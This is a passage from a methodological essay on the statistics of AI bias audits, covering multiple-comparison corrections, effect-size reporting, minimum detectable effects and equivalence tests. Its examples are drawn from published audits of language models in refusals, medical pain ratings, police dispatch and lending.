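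In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave four models exam questions in 18 subjects and told them to answer as a woman, a refugee or another persona. They compared accuracy between ten pairs of personas in each subject for each model, a total of 720 tests, but corrected only for the number of pairs within each persona type (one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for migrant status).

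| Audit | Tests | Correction | Significant before | Significant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | 368 | Benjamini-Hochberg, whole study | 281 | 276 |
| Young and Matthews | 1,386 | Benjamini-Hochberg, whole study | 25 | 0 |
| Young and Matthews | 1,386 | Holm, families of seven identities | 25 | 6 |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | 720 | Bonferroni, within persona type | 5 | 2 |
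| Gao and colleagues, race | 14 | Bonferroni, all models | 10 | 8 |
| Gao and colleagues, gender | 13 | Bonferroni, all models | 11 | 10 |

The whole-study correction removed almost no results in one audit and all of them in another because the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold depends on how many tests pass. With 276 of 368 results passing, the threshold was 276 × 0.05/368 = 0.0375, not much stricter than 0.05. In Young and Matthews' audit, even the smallest p-value, about 0.0007 when calculated from the published Holm-adjusted value, did not pass. An auditor could exploit this by adding tests of large, well-known effects to a family, making it easier for doubtful results to pass.

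AlDahoul and colleagues' main finding does not depend on a lenient correction. Of 92 usable comparisons between Black and White personas, 84 were significant before correction, and in 82 of those the models gave the Black persona more negative emotions. All 84 remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and 75 remain significant after the stricter Holm correction.

AlDahoul and colleagues tested separately whether the label changed the gaps, using interactions between the label and race. When a headline was labeled false, the Black–White gap widened significantly for GPT-5.4 mini on five of the six states and for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on three. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it narrowed or reversed. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap widened on four states when measured in odds but narrowed on three when measured in rating points, because nearly all the ratings had moved close to the maximum.

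Young and Matthews' results show how much can depend on which comparisons are grouped into a family. Each of their smaller families contains the seven identities for one model configuration, set of cases, cue and outcome. Six comparisons in these families remained significant after Holm correction, and all six showed higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients than for White men when the prompt stated race.

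There are 198 such families. In 96 of them the data come from only six cases, too few to produce a p-value small enough to pass the correction. If every true gap were zero, each of the other 102 would have up to a 5 percent chance of containing a false positive, so we would expect false positives in up to about five families. The six surviving comparisons come from five families.

Chance alone could produce this many results. Their common direction is harder to attribute to chance, since false positives should be spread over all seven identities and both directions. But three of the five families come from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the study had no directional hypothesis about its wider panel of models.

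The whole-study family also has a weakness, because 672 of its 1,386 tests come from the 96 families that could not pass, and they make the thresholds stricter for all the other tests. Leaving those 672 out would nearly double the thresholds, but still no result would pass.

Sorokovikova and colleagues' correction does not account for the 18 subjects and four models, but a stricter one would hardly matter. Only five of 720 results were significant, far below the 36 expected by chance at the 5 percent level, so the exam scores give no sign of a difference between personas. In a separate experiment, they asked four models what salary a job applicant should request. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant, when chance would give about 20. That excess is large enough to show, without any correction, that most of these differences are not sampling noise. However, each comparison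 uses 30 answers to one wording of the request, so the size of the differences may be specific to that wording.

Many audits also correct for only some of their comparisons. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) gave the user a Chilean name that suggested high or low social status, then asked three models for advice in nine areas of life. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across areas, models and measures. The overall effects were small and mostly not significant. Employment stood out for GPT-4o mini, whose tone was 0.48 standard deviations more positive toward high-status users. Qwen-2.5 also showed a significant difference in employment, but in favor of low-status users. Abeliuk and colleagues sensibly call such patterns descriptive.

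Haq and Saldías report no correction for multiple comparisons. The four regressions they selected contain 77 coefficients besides the intercepts, so about four would be significant by chance if all the true values were zero. Their central result is an 8.3-point gap in refusals between the stated Black and White identities. This gap is 6.4 standard errors from zero, even when the calculation ignores pairing, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a hundred million tests.

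Results with a single asterisk are much less secure. In Haq and Saldías's regard regression, one of the six three-way terms has a single asterisk, the term for the Black group, dialect and religion. The switch from a stated identity to dialect changed the Black–White regard gap by 0.03 more on religion prompts than on gender prompts. The published interval, 0.00 to 0.06, implies a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would require 0.008, and the term would also fail the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. Six independent tests have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one such asterisk when no real effect exists. Haq and Saldías were right to choose the simpler model for their analysis and draw no conclusion from this term.

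### Whether to correct at all

Some statisticians think these corrections solve the wrong problem. In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012), Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that true effects are rarely exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly overstating its size. A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests makes every confidence interval 63 percent wider but doesn't change the estimates. Gelman and his coauthors prefer partial pooling, which pulls the estimates toward each other.

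Young and Matthews' largest severity gap on the clinician-written cases came from the model Beam, which rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's, with a standard error of about 0.05. After the whole-study correction, this result is reported only as "not significant". Partial pooling would instead give an estimate of 0.09 points, if the true gaps for Black patients averaged 0.03 points across models with a standard deviation of 0.04. That estimate is more informative about how Beam behaves, but the standard deviation is an assumption here, and a real analysis would have to estimate it from a small number of related models.

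The case for error control is strongest when someone will act on a single result. If a regulator accuses a lender's model of discrimination, the lender will ask how many groups, products and prompts the regulator tried before finding a gap. With a family-wise correction, the regulator can respond with a stated error rate for the whole set of comparisons, which partial pooling doesn't provide because it is accurate only on average across groups.

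A vendor who wants a certificate of fairness could add hundreds of irrelevant tests so that the correction hides a real gap. An outside body should therefore set the family of tests in advance. It should also require evidence that the gaps are small, because a noisy audit can easily produce a nonsignificant result.

For exploratory audits, the best practice is probably to publish every estimate with its uncorrected interval, the partially pooled values, and the number of tests. Readers can then apply whatever correction suits their purpose. The Holm correction is more suitable for the few results that an auditor presents as findings about a named model.

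### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

A correction reduces the number of false positives, but it does not make the estimates that remain significant accurate. An estimate is more likely to be significant when chance has pushed it away from zero, so significant estimates are too large on average. The table gives the average significant estimate with the correct sign, for a standard error of 1 point.

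| True gap | Significant at 0.05 | Significant after Bonferroni for 36 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 points | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 4 points | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |

The stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. A true gap of 1 point can pass the Bonferroni threshold only if the estimate is above 3.2, more than three times its real size. Large gaps are exaggerated much less because their estimates can pass without being inflated by chance.

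The largest of many estimates tends to overestimate the true value when an auditor singles it out, with or without a significance test. Employment was the most striking of the nine areas in Abeliuk and colleagues' audit, so its difference of 0.48 standard deviations is likely to be too high.

An auditor who finds the largest gap in one set of prompts can avoid the upward bias in that estimate by measuring the gap again in another set. The second set needs new prompts as well as new responses, because the choice of prompts may have enlarged the first gap by chance. Auditors of language models have an advantage over researchers who study employers, since a second round may cost only a few dollars. Young and Matthews paid less than 16 dollars for all the commercial responses in their study. An auditor with a fixed set of cases can divide it in half at random, explore one half and test the result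 on the other.

### One primary test, fixed in advance

An auditor who names one primary test before collecting the data can run it at the full 5 percent level, no matter how many other tests the audit includes. The auditor corrects these secondary tests for multiple comparisons or labels them exploratory.

A design with an 80 percent chance of detecting a given gap in a single test has only a 35 percent chance after a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests. Restoring 80 percent power takes about twice as much data. That may be practical when prompts are easy to produce, but not when a physician has to write every case.

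An auditor can run several tests at the 5 percent level by fixing their order in advance and stopping at the first one that isn't significant. The auditor might test the overall Black–White gap first, then the gap in politics, then the gap in religion. Results after the first failure don't count as findings, even if their p-values are tiny. This procedure keeps the family-wise error rate at 5 percent, but a poor choice of first test can rule out every later finding.

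Preregistration also addresses unreported tests. An auditor can try ten prompt wordings and publish only the one with the largest gap, and a correction cannot account for the other nine if they are not reported. Auditors can select among outcome measures in the same way. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing these measures beforehand, though they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a standard set.

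Young and Matthews did not register either study and describe both as exploratory. They finalized their two hypotheses after they knew the results of the first study. For the second study, they saved the list of models, the sample sizes and the analysis script in a dated record before data collection ended. The record also shows each later change, so readers can tell which decisions came after they had seen interim results, but it doesn't establish a primary test.

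These results suggest that a future audit could use one primary test of whether models rate Black patients' pain higher than White patients' when the prompt states race, averaged over sex. With new cases and a list of models fixed in advance, that single test would need no correction for multiple comparisons. However, it could miss gaps that run in opposite directions in different models. An auditor who expects such variation could instead use a joint test of the model-by-race interactions as the primary test.

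Registering a comparison does not fix flaws in its design. If Haq and Saldías had registered their comparison of dialect with the stated White identity, the missing biography would still have confounded it.

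## Reporting how large a gap is

A correction for multiple testing can show that a gap is unlikely to be noise, but it does not measure the gap's size. Gemma refused 637 of 2,201 requests when users stated a Black identity, compared with 455 when they stated a White identity. Every figure below is calculated from those two counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in refusal rates | (637 − 455) / 2,201 | 8.3 points |
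| Ratio of refusal rates | 28.9% / 20.7% | 1.40 |
| Ratio of completion rates | 71.1% / 79.3% | 0.90 |
| Odds ratio | 0.407 / 0.261 | 1.56 |
| Requests per extra refusal | 2,201 / 182 | 12 |

A writer can accurately describe the same gap as a 56 percent rise in the odds of a refusal, which looks large, or as a 10 percent fall in completions, which looks small. A ratio also leaves out the starting rate, so "40 percent more refusals" would also describe a rise from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. An audit should give the two rates first, because readers can calculate all the other measures from them.

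### The "400% increase"

Haq and Saldías write in their conclusion that stating a Black identity results in "a 400% increase in the odds of refusal". The figure probably comes from the odds ratio of 4.19 in their additive mixed-effects model. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, so 4.19 is an increase of 319 percent, not 400. The 319 percent increase is for a given prompt and is much larger than the 56 percent increase over all responses.

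Many readers will also take "odds" to mean "probability". A refusal rate of 20.7 percent can't rise by 400 percent, because it would then exceed 100 percent. If the odds over all responses had risen by 400 percent, the refusal rate for the stated Black identity would have been 57 percent instead of 28.9. Haq and Saldías's results section gives the average marginal effect, 7.5 percentage points, which would have been a much better number for the conclusion.

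### Standardized differences

Percentage points work for yes-or-no outcomes, but the units of a rating or a classifier score often mean little to readers. Auditors therefore often report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Jacob Cohen suggested calling values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large when researchers had no better basis for judgment. These labels don't suit audits well. Gemma's refusal gap is 0.083/0.43 = 0.19 standard deviations, just short of "small", although it means one extra refusal for every 12 requests.

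The more serious problem is that auditors have several standard deviations to choose from. They can use the standard deviation of the outcome among all responses, among responses to the same prompt, or among repeated runs of one version of a prompt, where it can be close to zero.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, asked eleven models to assign a priority to invented emergency calls, from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate response by specialized personnel). They wrote two versions of each of 15 calls, in English and Mandarin, and ran each version 30 times per model at temperature 0, varying only the phrases that opened and closed the call. In one scenario, someone reports being followed home at night. Two models gave this call a much higher priority when the victim was a woman:

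| Model and language | Shift in priority | Cohen's d | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5, English | +0.93 levels | 5.20 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Mandarin | +1.47 levels | 2.22 | 0.66 |

DeepSeek's shift is larger, but its d is less than half of ERNIE's. A d of 5.20 would result if, for example, all 30 calls about a woman got one level and 28 of the 30 calls about a man got the level below. If the other two calls had also got the lower level, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be undefined. Here d mostly reflects how consistently a model gives the same answer. The shift in levels is more informative because each level corresponds to a different police response.

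### Tiny effects with tiny p-values

Standardizing is more useful for the regard gap, which is measured as a difference in a classifier's probability of negative regard. Haq and Saldías report effects from −0.008 to +0.016. Their table gives a variance of 0.03 between fragments and 0.03 within them, so the overall standard deviation is about √0.06 = 0.245. Because the variances are rounded, it could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.26, but the log-likelihood of their simplest regression also implies 0.245. The standard deviation within a fragment is about 0.17.

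The table below converts the four effects. The last column is calculated from these standard deviations and the number of responses in each condition.

| Comparison | Effect | In overall standard deviations | In within-fragment standard deviations | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black and stated White | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −1.3 |
| Stated Singaporean and stated White | −0.008 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −2.1 |
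| African American English and bare request | +0.006 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +1.7 |
| Singlish and bare request | +0.016 | +0.07 | +0.10 | +4.5 |

All four effects are very small, yet the one for Singlish has a p-value of about 0.000007. The regression uses 24,669 responses, including 4,384 to Singlish prompts and 4,302 to the bare request, so the standard error of that comparison is only

0.166 × √(1/4,384 + 1/4,302) = 0.0036

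With 100 responses in each condition, the standard error would be 0.023 and the same effect would have a p-value of about 0.5, but the effect would be just as important to users.

If the scores were normally distributed, a random Singlish response would be more negative than a random response to the bare request about 52 percent of the time. That is weak support for Haq and Saldías's warning that dialect speakers may face a "more hostile information landscape". But an average shift of 0.016 could mean that every response became slightly more negative, or that 16 in 1,000 went from 0 to 1, which would matter much more. Reporting the share of responses above a high score, such as 0.8, would help distinguish these cases. To judge whether an average shift of 0.016 is too small to matter, the auditor should set a margin in advance.

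### Outcomes in different units

Salinas and colleagues used 42 prompt templates to ask models for prices, salaries, chances of winning and places in a sports ranking. Their main model was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, so the results are now mostly useful as an illustration. The table gives average answers for Black and White names. The last column uses standard deviations calculated from the published confidence intervals, with 2,000 responses per race.

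| Amount to offer the named person | Black names | White names | Gap | Gap in percent | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | $74 | $154 | $80 | 52% | 0.65 |
| Car, no details | $16,410 | $18,718 | $2,308 | 12% | 0.52 |
| House, with description | $275,710 | $302,528 | $26,818 | 9% | 0.66 |
| Lawyer's salary, with experience | $67,228 | $69,338 | $2,110 | 3% | 0.24 |

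In dollars, the gap for the house is 335 times the gap for the bicycle. In percent, the bicycle gap is about six times larger, and in standard deviations the two are almost equal. A person selling a house cares about the dollars. The standard deviations show how the gap compares with the variation in GPT-4's answers.

Standardizing can also make a remedy look less effective. When Salinas and colleagues added a description of the car and its price-guide value to the prompt, the gap fell by 94 percent, from $2,308 to $146. In standard deviations it fell only from 0.52 to 0.27, because the extra information also made the answers much more alike. A similar numerical hint in the sports prompts made all the answers identical, so the standard deviation was zero and Salinas and colleagues had to leave those prompts out of their standardized results.

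Salinas and colleagues also averaged standardized answers across scenarios to compare the 40 names, and found that Black women's names had by far the worst results. This is a reasonable way to check whether a pattern depends on a few unusual names. It is a weaker measure of total harm, because a difference of half a standard deviation counts equally for a chess forecast and a house price. The average also excludes the 12 sports templates, which they had designed to elicit biases in favor of the marginalized group. An auditor who combines outcomes should state which ones the average includes and make sure that a higher score is always better for the person.

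### Exchange rates

A gap can be easier to understand when the auditor converts it into a quantity that is supposed to affect the decision, such as a credit score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) started from 1,000 real loan applications. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, six versions of each application, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790).

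The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White ones. One standard deviation of credit score, or 61 points, raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. The exchange rate is therefore

8.5 / 4.3 × 61 = 121 points of credit score

Bowen and colleagues report that Black applicants would need scores about 120 points higher for the same approval rate. The standard errors of the two effects are 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 99 to 142 points.

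The same calculation for interest rates gives about 30 points. The figures differ so much partly because credit scores had a modest effect on GPT-4 Turbo's approvals and a large effect on its interest rates. An exchange rate divides the gap by the effect of the yardstick, so it can be large because the bias is strong or because the yardstick hardly affects the decision. When the yardstick's effect is close to zero, the exchange rate is practically meaningless.

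The single figure of 120 points also does not show how the gap varies with credit score. The approval gap was 8.5 percentage points at an average credit score but 13.3 at a score of 654. In this balanced design, those estimates imply that an extra 61 points of credit score raised approvals by 6.7 percentage points for Black applicants and only 1.9 for White applicants. A Black applicant with an average score would need about 77 extra points to match the approval rate of a White applicant with an average score, while at a score of 654 the difference would be about 121 points. These numbers are rough because they assume that credit score has a linear effect, and only three scores were tested.

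A gap is often simpler to express in money. Bowen and colleagues estimate that the higher interest rate would cost the applicant with a score of 654 about $34,500 over an average-sized 30-year loan.

### Selection ratios

Employers in the United States often report a gap in hiring as a ratio of selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, regulators generally see evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Adverse impact means that the hiring procedure may unfairly exclude the group with the lower rate.

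The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal regulator of workplace discrimination, is withdrawing its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. It still appears to be pending as of early December 2026. Withdrawal would not change the underlying statute. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act still protects workers from AI hiring tools that create unfair barriers.

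An audit can't show whether an employer meets the four-fifths rule. The rule compares selection rates among real applicants from each group, who may differ in experience, education and many other factors that affect a hiring tool's output. An audit compares applications that are identical except for the cue, so its ratio reflects only the cue's effect.

The ratio also depends heavily on the overall selection rate. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, callback rates of 6.45 and 9.65 percent give a ratio of 0.67, well below four fifths. In Kline and colleagues' larger experiment, rates of 23.0 and 25.1 percent give a ratio of 0.92. Yet the gaps, 3.2 and 2.1 points, differ by only 1.1 points. A 3.2-point gap in the second experiment, with the higher rate still at 25.1 percent, would give a ratio of 0.87.

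Low selection rates also make the ratio unstable. Suppose a model treats two groups identically, and an auditor sends 1,000 independent applications for each. If the true selection rate is 2 percent, each group averages about 20 selections, and the lower rate will fall below four fifths of the higher one nearly half the time. At a selection rate of 5 percent this happens about a quarter of the time, and at 20 percent only about once in 70 audits. Even Bertrand and Mullainathan's ratio, from 4,870 résumés, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.81 if the results are independent.

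Gemma's outright refusals are rarer still, with 7 for the stated Black identity and 15 for the stated White one. The difference is only 0.4 percentage points, even though the ratio is 0.47, and the ratio's interval of 0.19 to 1.14 includes 1.

### Averaging many gaps

An audit with dozens of topics and models needs some kind of summary. One common choice is to drop the signs and average the absolute gaps, so that a gap of −4 points counts the same as one of +4. This exaggerates bias, because chance errors in either direction also become positive. If every true gap is zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points, the average absolute gap is

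3 × √(2/π) = 2.4 points

The table shows the average absolute gap for several true gaps.

| True gap in every topic | Standard error of 3 points | Standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Using more prompts per topic reduces the exaggeration because it lowers the standard error, while adding more topics only makes the 2.4 more precise. The exaggeration can also distort rankings, because a model with less consistent answers will look more biased.

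Guey and colleagues report average absolute shifts of 0.193 priority levels for signs of Muslim identity, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. The race scenarios compare a suspect described as a Black man with one whose race the caller does not mention. For four individual race results, the published shifts and values of d imply standard deviations between 0.4 and 0.7 levels. With standard deviations that large and 30 runs of each version, noise alone would produce an average absolute shift between 0.08 and 0.15, as large as the reported average for race. Noise probably contributed less than this, because these four results stood out for their large shifts, many other combinations of model and scenario had almost no variation, and each pair of calls used the same opening and closing phrases, which should cancel some of the noise. But the averages alone don't show how much of the 0.082 is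 noise.

An auditor can remove most of the exaggeration by subtracting the squared standard error from the square of each estimated gap, averaging the results, and taking the square root. In the example with no true gaps, the squared estimates average 9, and subtracting 3² leaves zero. In a real audit the average may be slightly negative, and the best estimate is then zero. The result is a typical size for the true gaps, though large gaps count for more than in an ordinary average.

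The average also depends on the choice of scenarios. In six of the 15 scenarios, a violent crime was in progress and the models almost always gave the same priority to both versions, so the average absolute shift was 0.015. In the nine more ambiguous scenarios, it was 0.207. An audit with more scenarios involving violent crimes in progress would have reported less bias in the same models.

Signed averages have the opposite weakness, since real gaps in opposite directions cancel. In English, signs of Muslim identity raised the average priority of a call about an abandoned bag in the subway by 0.385 levels and lowered that of a call about a man loitering near a monument by 0.233, both highly significant shifts. Their signed average is only +0.08, which would suggest that the cue hardly matters, while their absolute average is 0.31. The signed average is the right summary of whether one group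 does worse overall. To find out whether a cue affects decisions at all, an auditor needs the corrected typical size or, for a short list of scenarios, the individual gaps.

### What to state for each gap

The table lists what readers need to judge a gap and gives each item for Gemma's refusals. The intervals for the gap, the ratio and the overall odds ratio are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that responses are independent.

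| Item | Stated Black compared with stated White identity |
|---|---|
| Model and prompts | Gemma-3-12B, the same 2,201 sentence fragments for both identities |
| Difference between versions | One word in the user's biography |
| Outcome | No completed sentence; 98 percent of these responses were requests for clarification or similar evasions |
| Rates | 637 of 2,201 (28.9%) and 455 of 2,201 (20.7%) |
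| Gap | +8.3 percentage points (5.7 to 10.8) |
| Ratio of rates | 1.40 (1.26 to 1.55) |
| Odds ratio over all responses | 1.56 (1.36 to 1.79) |
| Odds ratio within prompts | 4.19 (3.24 to 5.43), from the additive mixed-effects model |
| Practical size | 83 extra refusals per 1,000 requests |
| Variation by topic | Counts by topic not published; no significant interaction between Black identity and topic |
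| Correction for multiple tests | None, but the gap is 6.4 standard errors from zero |
| Smallest gap that would matter | Not set in advance |

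## What a null result can rule out

When an audit finds no significant gap, the model may treat the groups almost equally, or the audit may have been too small or too noisy to show a difference. The p-value can't distinguish between these explanations, but researchers often assume the first. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimated that 76 to 85 percent of those that discussed a nonsignificant finding treated it as a sign of no effect.

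A second null result adds little if both studies are small. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can nearly always "replicate" a null finding by using few enough observations.

For example, Gemma's refusal gap between the stated Singaporean and White identities is not significant, but its confidence interval runs from −4.2 to 0.5 points, so the result doesn't show that Gemma treats the two alike.

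### The smallest gap an audit can reliably detect

*Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) proposes reporting an experiment's minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that has a stated chance, usually 80 percent, of producing a significant estimate.

An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would fall short. For 80 percent of them to pass, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero:

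minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

If all responses are independent, the Singaporean–White gap has a standard error of 1.20 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 3.4 points. The audit would very probably have detected a 5-point gap but would have missed a 2-point gap about 60% of the time.

MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate needs to be only about 70 percent as large as the minimum detectable effect to be statistically significant.

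Some researchers instead calculate "observed power" by treating their estimate as the true effect. The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* illustrates the problem with a simulation in which the true effect was +0.05 standard deviations and the real power was 11 percent. A researcher who estimated −0.19 would have calculated 78 percent power, for an effect in the wrong direction. The minimum detectable effect avoids this problem because it depends only on the standard error.

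Correcting for many tests raises the minimum detectable effect. With a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, an estimate has to be at least 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to 4.0 standard errors. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tests 30 to 190 concepts per model, reports minimum detectable effects for a design that includes such a correction.

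### Testing whether a gap is small

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting point. It assumes that the true gap is at least as large as a chosen margin and looks for evidence against that assumption. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the most common version, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the gap is above the lower margin, and the other whether it is below the upper margin:

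(gap + margin) / SE and (gap − margin) / SE

With a margin of 5 points, the test statistics for the Singaporean–White gap are (−1.86 + 5) / 1.20 = 2.6 and (−1.86 − 5) / 1.20 = −5.7. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the counts rule out a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. With a margin of 3 points, the first statistic falls to 0.95, with a p-value of 0.17, so the counts do not rule out a gap of −3 points or below.

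An equivalent but simpler rule is that the test passes if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests leaves 5 percent at one end. The table applies this rule to four of Gemma's refusal gaps, again treating responses as independent.

| Comparison | Gap in points (90% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Within 3 points? | Within 5 points? |
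|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black and stated White | +8.3 (6.1 to 10.4) | yes | no | no |
| Stated Singaporean and stated White | −1.9 (−3.8 to 0.1) | no | no | yes |
| African American English and bare request | +0.9 (−0.2 to 1.9) | no | yes | yes |
| Singlish and bare request | −3.7 (−4.5 to −2.9) | yes | no | yes |

With a margin of 3 points, only the stated Singaporean identity is inconclusive, neither clearly different from White nor clearly similar. With a margin of 5 points, the Singlish gap is both real and within the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) note in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that large samples often produce this combination.

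An equivalence test needs slightly more data than an ordinary test. The margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors for the test to have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true gap is zero. If the margin is less than 1.645 standard errors, the test can't pass, whatever the estimate is.

### Choosing the margin

A small change in the equivalence margin can change the conclusion. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment, tested whether a hiring system's error rate changes how much applicants value five safeguards. For four of them, the effect was equivalent to zero within the preregistered margin of 0.05. With a margin of 0.03, only two of the four were equivalent to zero, because the confidence intervals for the other two extended to 0.0304 and 0.0323.

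The best way to justify a margin is to explain what a gap of that size would mean in practice. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change a practical decision. For Gemma, a 3-point gap means 30 more failed requests per 1,000, and a company could decide in advance whether it would delay a release over that many.

Auditors can also take the margin from an earlier study. The test then shows whether that study's finding recurs, but not whether smaller gaps are harmless. When no better basis exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is a poor choice for a bias audit because an audit of 50 prompts would have a very wide margin, and a model could pass it as easily as an audit of 50,000.

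*Relative Bias* (2025) sets the margin as a multiple of the standard deviation of average bias scores across baseline models. A model could then pass because the other models share its bias, or because they differ so much that the margin is wide. The four-fifths rule is not a good basis for the margin either. Raghavan and Kim (2026) explain in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that the rule is not the legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally rejected it as a decisive test.

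An auditor who has not set a margin can report the smallest one the data would support, which is 3.8 points for the Singaporean–White gap. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what models can report about their own computation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such values "exclusion bounds" because they show which effects the data rule out, but not whether the remaining ones are small enough to ignore.

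### Does a margin excuse discrimination?

Some people would reject any margin above zero. *Disparate Statistics* (Tobia, 2017) argues for this position in US disparate impact law, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group even without intent. It argues that a court deciding whether a plaintiff has an initial case should ask how strong the evidence of a gap is, not whether the gap is large enough. Federal appeals courts disagree on this. One accepted a 1 percent difference in selection rates, while another called 4.5 percent trivial.

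The objection is strong for systems that make many decisions. If a model screens a million applicants from one group, a gap of half a percentage point affects 5,000 of them. But no finite audit can show that a gap is exactly zero, and refusing to set a margin doesn't make small gaps easier to find. It is better to treat the margin as a statement of which gap sizes the audit ruled out, and let the people responsible for the decision judge what is acceptable.

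The burden of proof matters as much as the margin. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes a test that assumes the gap is within a tolerance and certifies a violation only on strong evidence. A noisy audit usually clears the model under that rule, but would usually fail to clear it in an equivalence test. The paper also offers more sensitive tests for early warning, which raise more false alarms. Vendors who want to advertise a model as fair should have to pass an equivalence test, because otherwise they would benefit from collecting too little data.

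### The reversal in charitable aid

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tried to explain why audits of the same models disagree about which groups benefit. The benchmark has 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that signal the claimant's race and gender. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

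In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.14), Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places below White claimants on average (0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places below, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants showed no difference. Only Asian claimants therefore clearly went from an advantage in the ratings to a penalty in the rankings, and that penalty is small, about one place lost in every 15 rankings.

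Results on the money task depended more on how obvious the comparison was. When the appeals differed only in the names, the median model gave everyone an equal share every time. The average racial gap was $36 in these sets and $121 when the stories in the appeals also differed. Some of this increase may be noise, because Lukk averages absolute gaps and the amounts vary much more when the stories differ.

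### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal occurs in three areas that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each area, they paired each of 12 profiles with 40 names, which were the only cue to race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applicants at a time, with ties allowed.

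The models tied all four profiles in every set where only the names differed. They did the same in every set where only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties are not specific to race. The ranking results come from other sets, which mixed stronger and weaker profiles. In those sets, each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position.

The three areas, three formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian with White, and women with men) make 36 planned contrasts. None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The primary test, chosen before data collection, compared the Black–White gap in hiring between ratings and rankings. The difference was +0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

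That interval alone rules out little. A reversal that combined Lukk's largest rating advantage with the largest ranking penalty would be about 0.13 standard deviations, using the spread of the hiring data. That is well inside the interval, and the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting a reversal of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the interaction is not enough to support the argument by itself.

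### What the equivalence tests exclude

They rely more on equivalence tests, with margins equal to Lukk's published effects of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places. The table shows the Black–White results. The last column gives whichever end of the 90 percent interval is farther from zero. The hiring values are published, and the others are calculated from published intervals and standard errors.

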